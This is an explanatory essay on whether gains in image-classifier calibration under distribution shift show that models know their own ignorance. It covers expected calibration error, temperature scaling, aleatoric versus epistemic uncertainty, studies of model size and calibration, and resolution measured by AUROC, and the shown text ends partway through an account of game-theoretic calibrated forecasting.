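# What aggregate calibration gains do and do not show about a model's knowledge of its own ignorance

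## What is calibration, and what would it mean for a model to know its own ignorance?

Calibration is a property of probability forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days for which she forecast 20%, and so on. Machine-learning researchers adopted the idea for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Most of the work relevant here concerns image classifiers.

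An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list. For one photograph it might return 0.81 for "tabby cat", 0.12 for "lynx" and small probabilities for the other labels. Each probability is a credence, read as the model's degree of belief in that answer. Confidence is the credence in the top answer, here 0.81. Accuracy is the share of pictures on which the top answer is right.

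People want a model's confidence to match its accuracy so that they can act on the confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. If the network that detects obstructions has low confidence, the car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake. This only works if the network is often wrong when its confidence is low.

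### Measuring calibration

Take 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of them should be right. In general,

$$P(\text{top answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

This is called marginal calibration because the average is taken over the whole test set, across easy and hard pictures and all the classes. It is also called top-label calibration because it concerns only the top answer, so the 0.12 for "lynx" could be badly off without violating the condition. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), the source for much of what follows, adopts it as a slightly weaker but more practical standard than calibration for every label at once.

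Nobody can check the condition exactly, since a model rarely produces precisely the same confidence twice. So researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal; points below the diagonal mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. With n predictions sorted into bins B₁ to B_M,

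$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Each bin contributes the gap between its accuracy and its confidence, weighted by its share of the predictions. Here is a made-up test set of 1,000 images with three bins.

| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
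| 2/3 to 1 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.08, or 8%. This is realistic, since Guo and colleagues typically found values between 4% and 10% for uncorrected networks. They used 15 bins, while Minderer and colleagues used 100, each with the same number of images.

Over the whole set, average confidence is 0.715 and accuracy is 0.645, a difference of 0.07. The ECE is a little higher because the model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, and the absolute values in the formula keep these errors from canceling. Errors within a bin can still cancel. The middle bin has 135 right answers out of 300, and the ECE would be the same whether those 135 were scattered at random or consisted of every dog and no cats.

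A cheap repair exists for a model that is too confident across the board. Before it produces probabilities, a network computes a raw score for each label, and a standard function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every score by a single number T, the temperature, before that step:

$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

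where $z_k$ is the raw score for label k. Suppose there are two labels with scores 2 and 0. At T = 1 the confidence is 0.88. At T = 2 it falls to 0.73, and at T = 0.5 it rises to 0.98. The label with the highest score stays on top whatever T is, so accuracy does not change at all. According to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), the best T usually comes out above 1, because deep networks tend to be overconfident.

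Researchers choose the T that makes the correct labels most probable on a set of labelled images kept out of the final test. For one 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% by adjusting only T. Because T is the same for every image, it corrects the overall level of confidence but adds no information about any particular image.

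A deep ensemble takes more work because it involves training several networks separately on the same task, each from different random starting weights, and averaging their predictions. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed this method for estimating uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, with five networks as the default.

### Distribution shift

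A model can be well calibrated on pictures like the ones it trained on and badly calibrated on others. A difference between the training data and the test data is called distribution shift. In one common kind, the pictures change but the meaning of the labels stays the same. *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that trains on photographs of dogs and then has to label a drawing of a dog.

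Experiments usually start with ImageNet, which has roughly 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, plus a validation set that most researchers use for testing. Four other test sets reuse its classes but depart from it in quite different ways.

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images from the photo site Flickr, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, which they attributed to the new images being slightly harder.

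*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which consists of the ordinary ImageNet validation images with artificial corruptions. There are 15 kinds, including noise, blur, fog, snow and pixelation, each applied at five levels of severity. The levels let researchers increase the shift gradually and measure how accuracy and confidence change.

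*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 images from 200 ImageNet classes that uses renditions such as paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, toys and tattoos instead of ordinary photographs. ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized network, misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary images from those classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

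ImageNet-A differs from the others because its makers chose the images for being difficult. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded large numbers of natural photographs and discarded every one that a pair of ResNet-50 networks could classify, as well as any for which either network gave the correct label more than 15% probability. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 pictures, had 8,925 left after this filter, and picked 80 by hand. The finished set has 7,500 images from 200 classes. People classify about 90% of them correctly, while DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, classifies about 2% correctly.

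How a model should behave under shift depends on these differences. Heavy blur destroys information, so at some point even a perfect observer should become less sure what the picture shows. The photographs in ImageNet-A are clear and still contain the information needed to identify the object. A model that lowers its confidence on both is responding to missing information in the blurred images and to its own inability to use the available information in ImageNet-A.

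### Two reasons for a credence of 0.5

The same probability can stand for two very different situations, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows with a pair of examples. Your credence that a fair coin will land heads should be 0.5. If you know no Swahili and someone asks whether "kichwa" means head or tail, 0.5 again seems right. You could settle the Swahili question with a dictionary (it means head), but no book will tell you how the coin will land.

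Let Q(x) be the true conditional probability of the outcome given everything in the input x. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains even for someone who knows Q(x). Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing Q(x). For the coin, Q is 0.5 and you know it, so all your uncertainty is aleatoric. For the Swahili word, Q is 1 for "head" and 0 for "tail", so all your uncertainty is epistemic.

Many real cases mix the two. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin that someone has just handed you, which may be slightly bent. You could learn nearly everything about its bias from a thousand practice tosses, but the next toss would be as random as before.

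A little arithmetic makes the split visible. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), aleatoric uncertainty is by definition the variance of the outcome given the input, and all other uncertainty counts as epistemic. For a yes-or-no outcome the variance given the input is Q(1 − Q). If a credence p is the average of the values Q might have, then

$$p(1-p) = \text{average of } Q(1-Q) + \text{variance of } Q.$$

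The left side is the total uncertainty, the first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part. With p = 0.5, the total is always 0.25. The split is 0.25 + 0 for the fair coin, 0 + 0.25 for the Swahili word, and 0.09 + 0.16 for a coin that you know is biased 90% one way, without knowing which way. All three give a credence of 0.5, so you can't recover the split from the credence alone.

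The split also depends on what counts as the input. If you knew the exact position and speed of the coin as it left the thumb, you could predict the toss better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this example that the distinction has a clear meaning only relative to a chosen model of the situation. The common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the "reducible" part has the same problem. For an image classifier, the natural choice of input is the image. If a blurred picture fits a husky and a wolf equally well, the uncertainty about the label is aleatoric, even though the photographer knows which animal it was.

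No one can directly check how much epistemic uncertainty a model ought to have. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) distinguishes three levels. The outcome has a correct value, which the dataset contains. The probability of the outcome, Q(x), also has a correct value, but it is hidden. You can estimate a coin's bias by tossing it repeatedly, but a dataset typically has one label for each image, which is like tossing each coin once. Asking many people to label the same image helps, and a few datasets do this. The third level is how unsure the model should be about Q(x), and here Bengs and colleagues find no ground truth. The answer depends on the model's starting assumptions as well as on the data. For instance, giving a model a more flexible range of hypotheses increases its epistemic uncertainty even though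 the images are the same.

So a benchmark cannot score a model's ignorance against an answer key, as it does with labels. Any evidence has to be indirect, and we need to be clear about what it is evidence for.

### What "knowing its own ignorance" could mean

Researchers and commentators who credit a model with knowing what it does not know could have at least three things in mind.

The least demanding requirement is that a model's confidence matches its accuracy on average. This is marginal calibration, and ECE measures how far a model falls short of it. If a hospital sends every scan with confidence below 0.9 to a doctor, marginal calibration lets it predict how many mistakes the model will make on the rest, as long as the new scans resemble the test scans.

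A patient wants more than that. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, she cares how reliable the result is in her own case, and an average over other people's results does not tell her. So a second thing to ask for is that each credence should be close to Q(x), the true conditional probability for that very case. A model that achieved this everywhere would automatically be calibrated on average, but the reverse does not hold. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, explain why with two coins that have opposite biases. A predictor that cannot tell the coins apart gives heads 50% every time, and over many tosses of both it is perfectly calibrated. It is also wrong about each coin. (The technical name for the resulting error is grouping loss.)

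People often confuse a calibrated score with the true probability. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) collects examples from the research literature. Some papers use "posterior probability" without making clear whether they mean the model's output or the true value. Others give an incorrect plain-English definition of calibration. Still others define their terms correctly but then assume that a calibrated score must be close to the true probability, which it may not be.

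The third possibility is that the model can tell uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to chance. This is probably what most people would mean by knowing one's own ignorance. Somebody who gives "kichwa means head" a credence of 0.5 and adds "but I don't speak Swahili" knows her own ignorance, even though her credence is far from the true value of 1, because she reports both a probability and how much she knows about it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow a similar example about weather, in which a forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% and be quite unsure of that figure because she has so little data. A classifier's confidence is a single number, and as the arithmetic above showed, we can't tell from a single number how much of the uncertainty is due to ignorance and how much is due to chance.

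A model could therefore be calibrated on average even if its credences are not close to Q(x) and it cannot tell ignorance from chance. It could also recognise its ignorance when its credence is far from Q(x), as the honest non-speaker of Swahili does. If every credence equalled Q(x), the model would have no ignorance to recognise, and a credence of 0.5 would always reflect chance. No real classifier achieves this, least of all on unfamiliar data.

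### The inference from calibration under shift

Minderer and colleagues found that under distribution shift, calibration improves with model size for most of the model families they tested. It is easy to infer from this the stronger claim that larger models track epistemic uncertainty.

A model ought to be most ignorant about unfamiliar pictures. Suppose a small and a large classifier are each right on 80% of ordinary photographs and 50% of sketches. On the sketches, the small classifier's average confidence stays at 0.75, while the large one's drops to 0.55. It looks very much as if the large classifier has detected its own ignorance.

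The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse calibration with a model's knowledge of its own ignorance. Minderer and colleagues describe calibration as how accurately a model's scores reflect its "predictive uncertainty", a term that covers both ignorance and chance. Tran and colleagues list ECE among the measures of uncertainty that can help users know when to trust a prediction, though they also test separately whether a model can pick out its likely mistakes and detect objects from classes it has never seen. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured calibration, then separately tested whether a network "knows what it knows" by checking that its uncertainty rises on inputs from a completely different dataset.

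The premise of the inference directly concerns only the least demanding of the three meanings, that confidence matches accuracy on average. The conclusion is about telling ignorance from chance. Researchers compute ECE from each prediction's confidence and whether the top answer was right. The formula includes neither Q(x) nor the reason the model was unsure. So if lower calibration error under shift is a sign that larger models track their own ignorance, it must be for some reason beyond the definition of ECE.

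## What has been measured about model size and calibration under distribution shift?

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that neural networks of the time were worse calibrated than those of a decade earlier. Larger networks tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones, and calibration could deteriorate even while accuracy improved. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) found that accuracy and calibration both declined as distribution shift increased. They also found that methods that improved calibration on familiar data did not necessarily do so on shifted data.

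Anyone who had read both papers in 2020 would have expected a large network on unfamiliar pictures to be about the worst case.

### The 180-model study

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families. Models in a family share a design and training method but often differ in size. They used 79 test sets: ordinary ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, and the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C.

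Three of the families matter most here. BiT models are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, and have 25.5 million to 936.5 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The Vision Transformer, or ViT, cuts the picture into patches and processes them with a design originally developed for text. ViT models have about 87 million to 633 million parameters. MLP-Mixer uses neither convolution nor the transformer's mechanism for relating patches to each other. Models in all three families are first trained on a large labelled collection of images, a stage called pretraining, and then trained further on ImageNet.

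The researchers tested each model twice, once with its raw probabilities and once after temperature scaling. They fitted the temperature on 10,000 ordinary ImageNet images and tested on the other 40,000, also excluding corrupted copies of the first 10,000 from the tests. They used the same temperature on the shifted test sets without refitting it.

On ordinary ImageNet, the old pattern still held, but weakly. Within most families, larger models were much more accurate but had slightly higher calibration error after temperature scaling. A small ViT got 19.4% of images wrong with an ECE of 0.010, and a large one 11.8% with an ECE of 0.017. The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, a family trained on social media pictures and their hashtags, whose larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. The differences between families were more striking. ViT and MLP-Mixer were highly accurate and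 well calibrated compared with older networks, including the ones that had worried Guo and colleagues.

As the corruptions in ImageNet-C became more severe, calibration error and classification error both rose, but more slowly for larger models. In most families, larger models therefore tended to have lower ECE at high severity, the reverse of the trend without shift. This reversal was clearest after temperature scaling. ViT and MLP-Mixer stayed better calibrated than the other families, with or without temperature scaling.

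The three sets of natural images gave a similar picture. The models that did best on ordinary ImageNet, in the sense that no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated, also did best on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Accuracy and calibration went together under shift. In some families the relationship was regular enough to fit a simple power law,

$$\text{ECE} \approx a \times (\text{classification error})^k,$$

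with a and k differing from family to family.

This is good evidence that the reversal is real, at least for these families, and Minderer and colleagues checked their main comparisons using other ways of computing calibration error and other measures of forecast quality. But the paper's overview of its models has only 28 entries in eight families, with at most five per family, so each family's size trend depends on a handful of networks. The changes in ECE were also much smaller than the changes in accuracy. For BiT on ordinary ImageNet, even the direction of the relationship between accuracy and ECE depended on the number of bins.

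### Newer networks start out underconfident

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three established networks (a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). It tested only one network per family, so it could compare generations of models but could not isolate the effect of size. The shifted data were ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, covering 19 kinds of corruption at five severities.

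On ordinary ImageNet the newer networks were more accurate and had clearly worse raw calibration. The table shows one of each generation.

| Network | Accuracy | ECE, raw | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (newer) | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Vision Transformer (established) | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA also erred in an unfamiliar direction, as they were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues say this contradicts the 2021 finding that accuracy and calibration had improved together, which is fair for the raw probabilities. After temperature scaling, however, ConvNeXt is both the more accurate and the better calibrated of the two, so much of the conflict for this pair is due to the overall level of confidence.

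Under shift to ImageNet-V2, the newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The same split appeared on corrupted images, where the newer networks' ECE fell as the corruption got worse. On ImageNet-A, the older networks' calibration got much worse, while the newer networks' calibration stayed roughly stable and ConvNeXt's improved slightly.

A model can be better calibrated on shifted images even though it classifies them less accurately. Hekler and colleagues explain that shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets the underconfidence these networks start with. Minderer and colleagues had already found that the raw calibration of one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, could improve as corruption increased. After temperature scaling, that family's ECE rose with corruption, as it did for the other families.

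### Recalibration can backfire

Temperature scaling, the obvious fix if the newer networks are simply too cautious, works very well on familiar images, as the table shows, but it can worsen calibration under severe shift. It raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth, compared with no recalibration. None of the three more elaborate recalibration methods that Hekler and colleagues tried avoided the problem. For ConvNeXt, recalibration helped considerably on ImageNet-V2 but worsened calibration on ImageNet-A. For EVA, it worsened calibration even on ImageNet-V2.

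Suppose, as an invented example, that a network has average confidence 0.77 and accuracy 0.86 on familiar photographs. Temperature scaling would set T below 1, which sharpens the probabilities until average confidence is about 0.86. The network is then tested on hard pictures, where its raw confidence and its accuracy both average 0.60. The same T still sharpens the probabilities, perhaps to an average of 0.70, which makes the network overconfident by 10 points on pictures where its average confidence had matched its accuracy before scaling.

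Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, trace the problem to the difficulty of the data, which they define as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. The procedure that selects T penalises a low probability on the correct label, so wrong answers add far more to the penalty than right ones. The best T therefore depends on how many of the calibration images the model gets wrong. For one ResNet on ImageNet, the difficulty was 0.27, or about 27 wrong answers for every 100 right ones. They then built calibration sets of higher and lower difficulty from the same source of images. Calibration on ordinary ImageNet suffered when the difficulty of the calibration set was far from 0.27.

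The proposed remedy is to fit one temperature on ordinary data and another on an artificially hard set with ten wrong answers for every right one, then blend the two. The lower the model's average confidence on new images compared with familiar ones, the more weight goes to the temperature from the hard set. This generally improved calibration under shift without hurting it on familiar data, but it relies on average confidence dropping when the images get harder.

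Hekler and colleagues found that after recalibration the newer networks still had lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shift.

### Size, data or architecture?

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in other ways too. They may have been trained on more data or for longer, or may come from a more recent family, and any of these differences could affect calibration.

Minderer and colleagues directly tested the effect of pretraining data by comparing BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, a range of about 230-fold. For the smallest BiT network, the ECE on ordinary ImageNet after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. A larger network's ECE varied more (0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236), but in no consistent direction. In a further experiment, they varied the number of images and the length of pretraining separately,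 holding the other fixed. The number of images again made little difference, but longer pretraining made the networks more accurate and slightly worse calibrated. For one network, classification error fell from 23.2% to 17.6% while ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.028.

Neither size nor data could give a BiT network the calibration of a ViT at the same accuracy, so they concluded that architecture was probably a major factor. They speculated that doing without convolution might help. Their own results give some reason for caution, because the training method matters even when the architecture is much the same. SimCLR models, which are pretrained without labels, use the same general type of convolutional network as BiT but were worse calibrated at a given accuracy.

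In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) later reached different conclusions about both data and architecture. They evaluated 326 networks on ordinary ImageNet and compared groups matched as closely as possible on everything except the factor being studied. Their calibration error combines ECE with a related measure and is much smaller than the ECEs above, so the figures below are comparable only with each other.

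| Factor | Calibration error, first group | Calibration error, second group | Significant at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, for convolutional networks | 0.0048 (ImageNet only) | 0.0026 (about ten times more images) | Yes |
| Data, for transformers | 0.0046 (ImageNet only) | 0.0027 (about ten times more images) | Yes |
| Architecture, at similar size | 0.0048 (convolutional) | 0.0046 (transformer) | No |

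More data nearly halved the calibration error, while architecture made almost no difference. With one modern training recipe, calibration error was 0.0048 after 100 passes through the data, 0.0026 after 300 and 0.0030 after 600. Across all 326 networks, Hesse and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between calibration error and number of parameters.

It is unclear why the two studies disagree about data. Minderer and colleagues varied the data within a single model family, while Hesse and colleagues compared 14 convolutional networks and 16 transformers of many designs, so the benefit of extra data may not extend to BiT. The second study covers a broader range of models, so I would not put much weight on the claim that data is irrelevant. But both studies' figures come from familiar images, where nobody was claiming that larger models are better calibrated.

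The best evidence on how pretraining affects calibration under shift comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides from a lab with a different staining protocol, and eye scans from patients in another country. Some models started from random weights, and others started from foundation models, which are large networks that have already learned general features from huge image collections. The models that started from foundation models were substantially better calibrated under shift, whichever recalibration method the researchers applied. Because the foundation models were also bigger, the researchers compared model sizes separately, and they attribute the improvement to pretraining rather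 than size.

This does not refute the size trend reported in 2021, because that trend appeared within model families and BiT, ViT and MLP-Mixer were all extensively pretrained. But if a large pretrained network is better calibrated than a small one trained from scratch, that is weak evidence about the effect of size.

In the same study, adding texture images to the calibration images, equal to about 10% of the original set, improved calibration under shift for single models on all eight tasks. The textures were unrelated to mammograms or any of the other tasks. Adding them often worsened calibration on familiar data. This pattern is roughly what we would expect from the explanation based on difficulty, if the textures act as hard cases.

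The ranking of architectures also changes on medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on four medical tasks: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. The datasets ranged from 780 images to more than 109,000. On all four, the convolutional networks (ResNet and the newer ConvNeXt) were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers (ViT and the newer BEiT).

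When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images, calibration error rose together with classification error for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose expected calibration error had fallen on corrupted ImageNet images. They infer that the earlier robustness came from training on vast numbers of similar images rather than from the architecture. They did not run the controlled experiments needed to confirm this, but the reversal shows that a calibration advantage on ImageNet may not carry over to another field.

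### Image-text models

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learns from pictures paired with text from the web. To classify a photograph, it compares the picture with a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match. It can do this zero-shot, meaning without training on any labelled ImageNet pictures. ImageNet is therefore not "familiar" to CLIP in quite the way it is to a ViT trained on it.

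In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP and found them well calibrated for their accuracy, but later work with more versions found that this did not hold generally. According to *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), zero-shot CLIP models are not consistently better calibrated than other models under shift, and their calibration depends mainly on the source and quantity of their training data. Models trained on different subsets of LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, could have similar accuracy but quite different calibration. A companion study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), attributes the good 2021 result mainly to models trained on OpenAI's own dataset.

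The choice of training data can change a CLIP model's calibration even when its accuracy stays about the same, so a single ECE for "CLIP" doesn't mean much unless the reader knows which CLIP model was measured.

Temperature scaling helps image-text models more reliably than it helps ordinary classifiers. In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) compared 35 image-text models with networks trained on ImageNet, using shifted test sets that included sketches and artistic renditions. Before scaling, the image-text models were not reliably better calibrated. After scaling, their average ECE fell to 0.05, while that of the ImageNet networks rose to 0.15. About 40 to 50 labelled images were enough to fit the temperature, and the scaling still worked when those images came from CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes and different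 labels. Recalibration therefore worked for these models under a change of data where it had failed for EVA.

More recent measurements also vary widely. Hesse and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.0337 for image-text models on ordinary ImageNet, against 0.0044 for comparable networks with standard training. For zero-shot CLIP on four shifted variants of ImageNet, *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists ECEs from 3.01% to 8.61%, averaging 5.04%. On ten more specialised collections of subjects such as pets, cars and food, *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a range from 1.60% to 9.12%. These errors are fairly low by 2017 standards, but the highest ECE is more than five times the lowest for nominally the same kind of model.

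In *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that fine-tuning a CLIP model for a particular task can worsen its calibration, especially on classes that were not part of the fine-tuning. They correct the model's confidence on each image using the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' raw scores. Across 11 datasets and five fine-tuning methods, the correction improved calibration on both the classes used in fine-tuning and new ones.

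An adversarial change is a small alteration to a picture, designed to make a model fail. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that such changes lower CLIP's accuracy and often lower its uncertainty too, leaving it severely miscalibrated. A model whose confidence falls appropriately on blurred photographs or sketches may therefore become more confident on adversarially altered pictures.

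### Language models

Language models show no simple size trend either. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics questions. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated at every size when they answered directly, although earlier studies with multiple-choice questions had found improvement with scale. Instruction training often made the models overconfident, and step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on mathematics. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that image classifiers are less consistent because developers often keep training them as long as they make fewer mistakes, even if their probabilities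 get worse, whereas developers stop training a language model before its loss on unseen text starts to rise. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five leading models of late 2025 on KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes-or-no questions about events after their training data ended. These models stated their confidence, so it didn't have to be inferred from repeated samples. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ECE, at 0.120, and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the highest, at 0.395. The GPT-5.2 figure is probably too high. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 almost certainly gave its confidence in its own answer, since it answered "no" 231 times and gave a number above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. Read that way, its average confidence was 80% and its accuracy 65%, so it was still overconfident, but by about 15 points rather than 40.

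## How can calibration error fall without better knowledge of when the model is wrong?

Suppose a network's accuracy falls from 0.86 on sharp photographs to 0.50 on badly blurred ones, while its ECE never rises above 0.02. Its average confidence must also have fallen, because average confidence and average accuracy can't differ by more than the ECE. On the worst images, average confidence must therefore lie between 0.48 and 0.52. When Minderer and colleagues applied temperature scaling, they fitted each temperature only on clean ImageNet images, so any drop in confidence on corrupted images came from the network's own response to them.

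This is useful because someone running such a network on new, unlabelled pictures could use its average confidence to estimate how many of its answers are wrong.

A network could have low calibration error on both sharp and blurred pictures by responding only to blur. If it is right on 80% of sharp pictures and 50% of blurred ones, and gives every sharp picture a confidence of 0.8 and every blurred picture 0.5, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero on both sets. But among the blurred pictures, its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

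### Calibration without resolution

Resolution is how well a model's confidence separates the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 1 when the separation is perfect and 0.5 when there is none. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) notes that psychologists who study how well people judge their own knowledge have used a closely related measure for decades, also called "resolution".

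Two hypothetical models are each tested on 200 pictures. Model A gives every picture a confidence of 0.8 and gets 160 right. Model B gives 100 pictures a confidence of 0.95 and gets 95 right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.65 and gets 65 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy on the most confident half | 80% (any half will do) | 95% |
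| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.14 |

For Model A every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Model B has 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which makes 6,400 possible pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 95 × 35 = 3,325 of them, and 2,750 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 4,700 out of 6,400, or 0.73. The Brier score in the last row is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Model B has the better Brier score because the score depends on resolution as well as calibration.

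AUROC can also mislead. In the blur example, it is 0.5 within the sharp pictures and within the blurred ones, but pooling equal numbers of each would raise it to 0.66. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard datasets can therefore make a model appear to have resolution that it doesn't have on any one of them.

Galil and colleagues give a more extreme example, with two models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. The first is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. The second is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. It has a very poor ECE of 0.4 but an AUROC of 1. An investor who acted only on its predictions with confidence 0.6 would never lose money on them.

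Real networks are less extreme, but their calibration can also be better while their resolution is worse. Galil and colleagues measured both for 523 networks on ordinary ImageNet. Overall, networks with lower ECE tended to have higher AUROC, with a rank correlation of −0.44. Within families, the correlation could go either way, from −0.74 for 33 ResNets to +0.76 for 28 XCiT models (a type of vision transformer). Among the XCiTs, then, the better calibrated networks were usually worse at ranking their errors. As XCiT models got bigger, their ECE improved and their AUROC deteriorated, so relying on ECE alone would have hidden the larger models' weaker ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. In another family, DLA, ECE deteriorated and AUROC improved as the models got bigger.

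### Calibration with no knowledge at all

Model A needs to know its own overall accuracy, but a forecaster can become calibrated while knowing nothing in advance. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who can randomize can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, for any sequence of events. If she forecasts the weather, for example, she sees each day's weather before making the next forecast, but she needs no theory of the weather, and there may be no pattern in it to find.

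The forecaster must randomize to guarantee calibration. Suppose her method is fixed and an opponent who knows it controls the weather, making it rain exactly when her forecast is below 50%. It then always rains on the days when she forecasts 30% and never rains on the days when she forecasts 70%, so she can't be calibrated. If she chooses her forecasts partly at random, the opponent can no longer know them in advance.

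*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker" who picks the weather. The game lasts a fixed number of days, and forecasts must be multiples of 10%.

First suppose that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including the probabilities behind any random choices. Each day she works out the chance of rain and announces it, rounded to the nearest 10%. When she announces 70%, the true chance is between 65% and 75%. If she does so on enough days, chance variation adds an error of at most about five points, so it rains on 60% to 80% of them. The same is true of every other forecast she uses often. So for any strategy the rainmaker could choose, she has a way of forecasting that keeps her close to calibrated.

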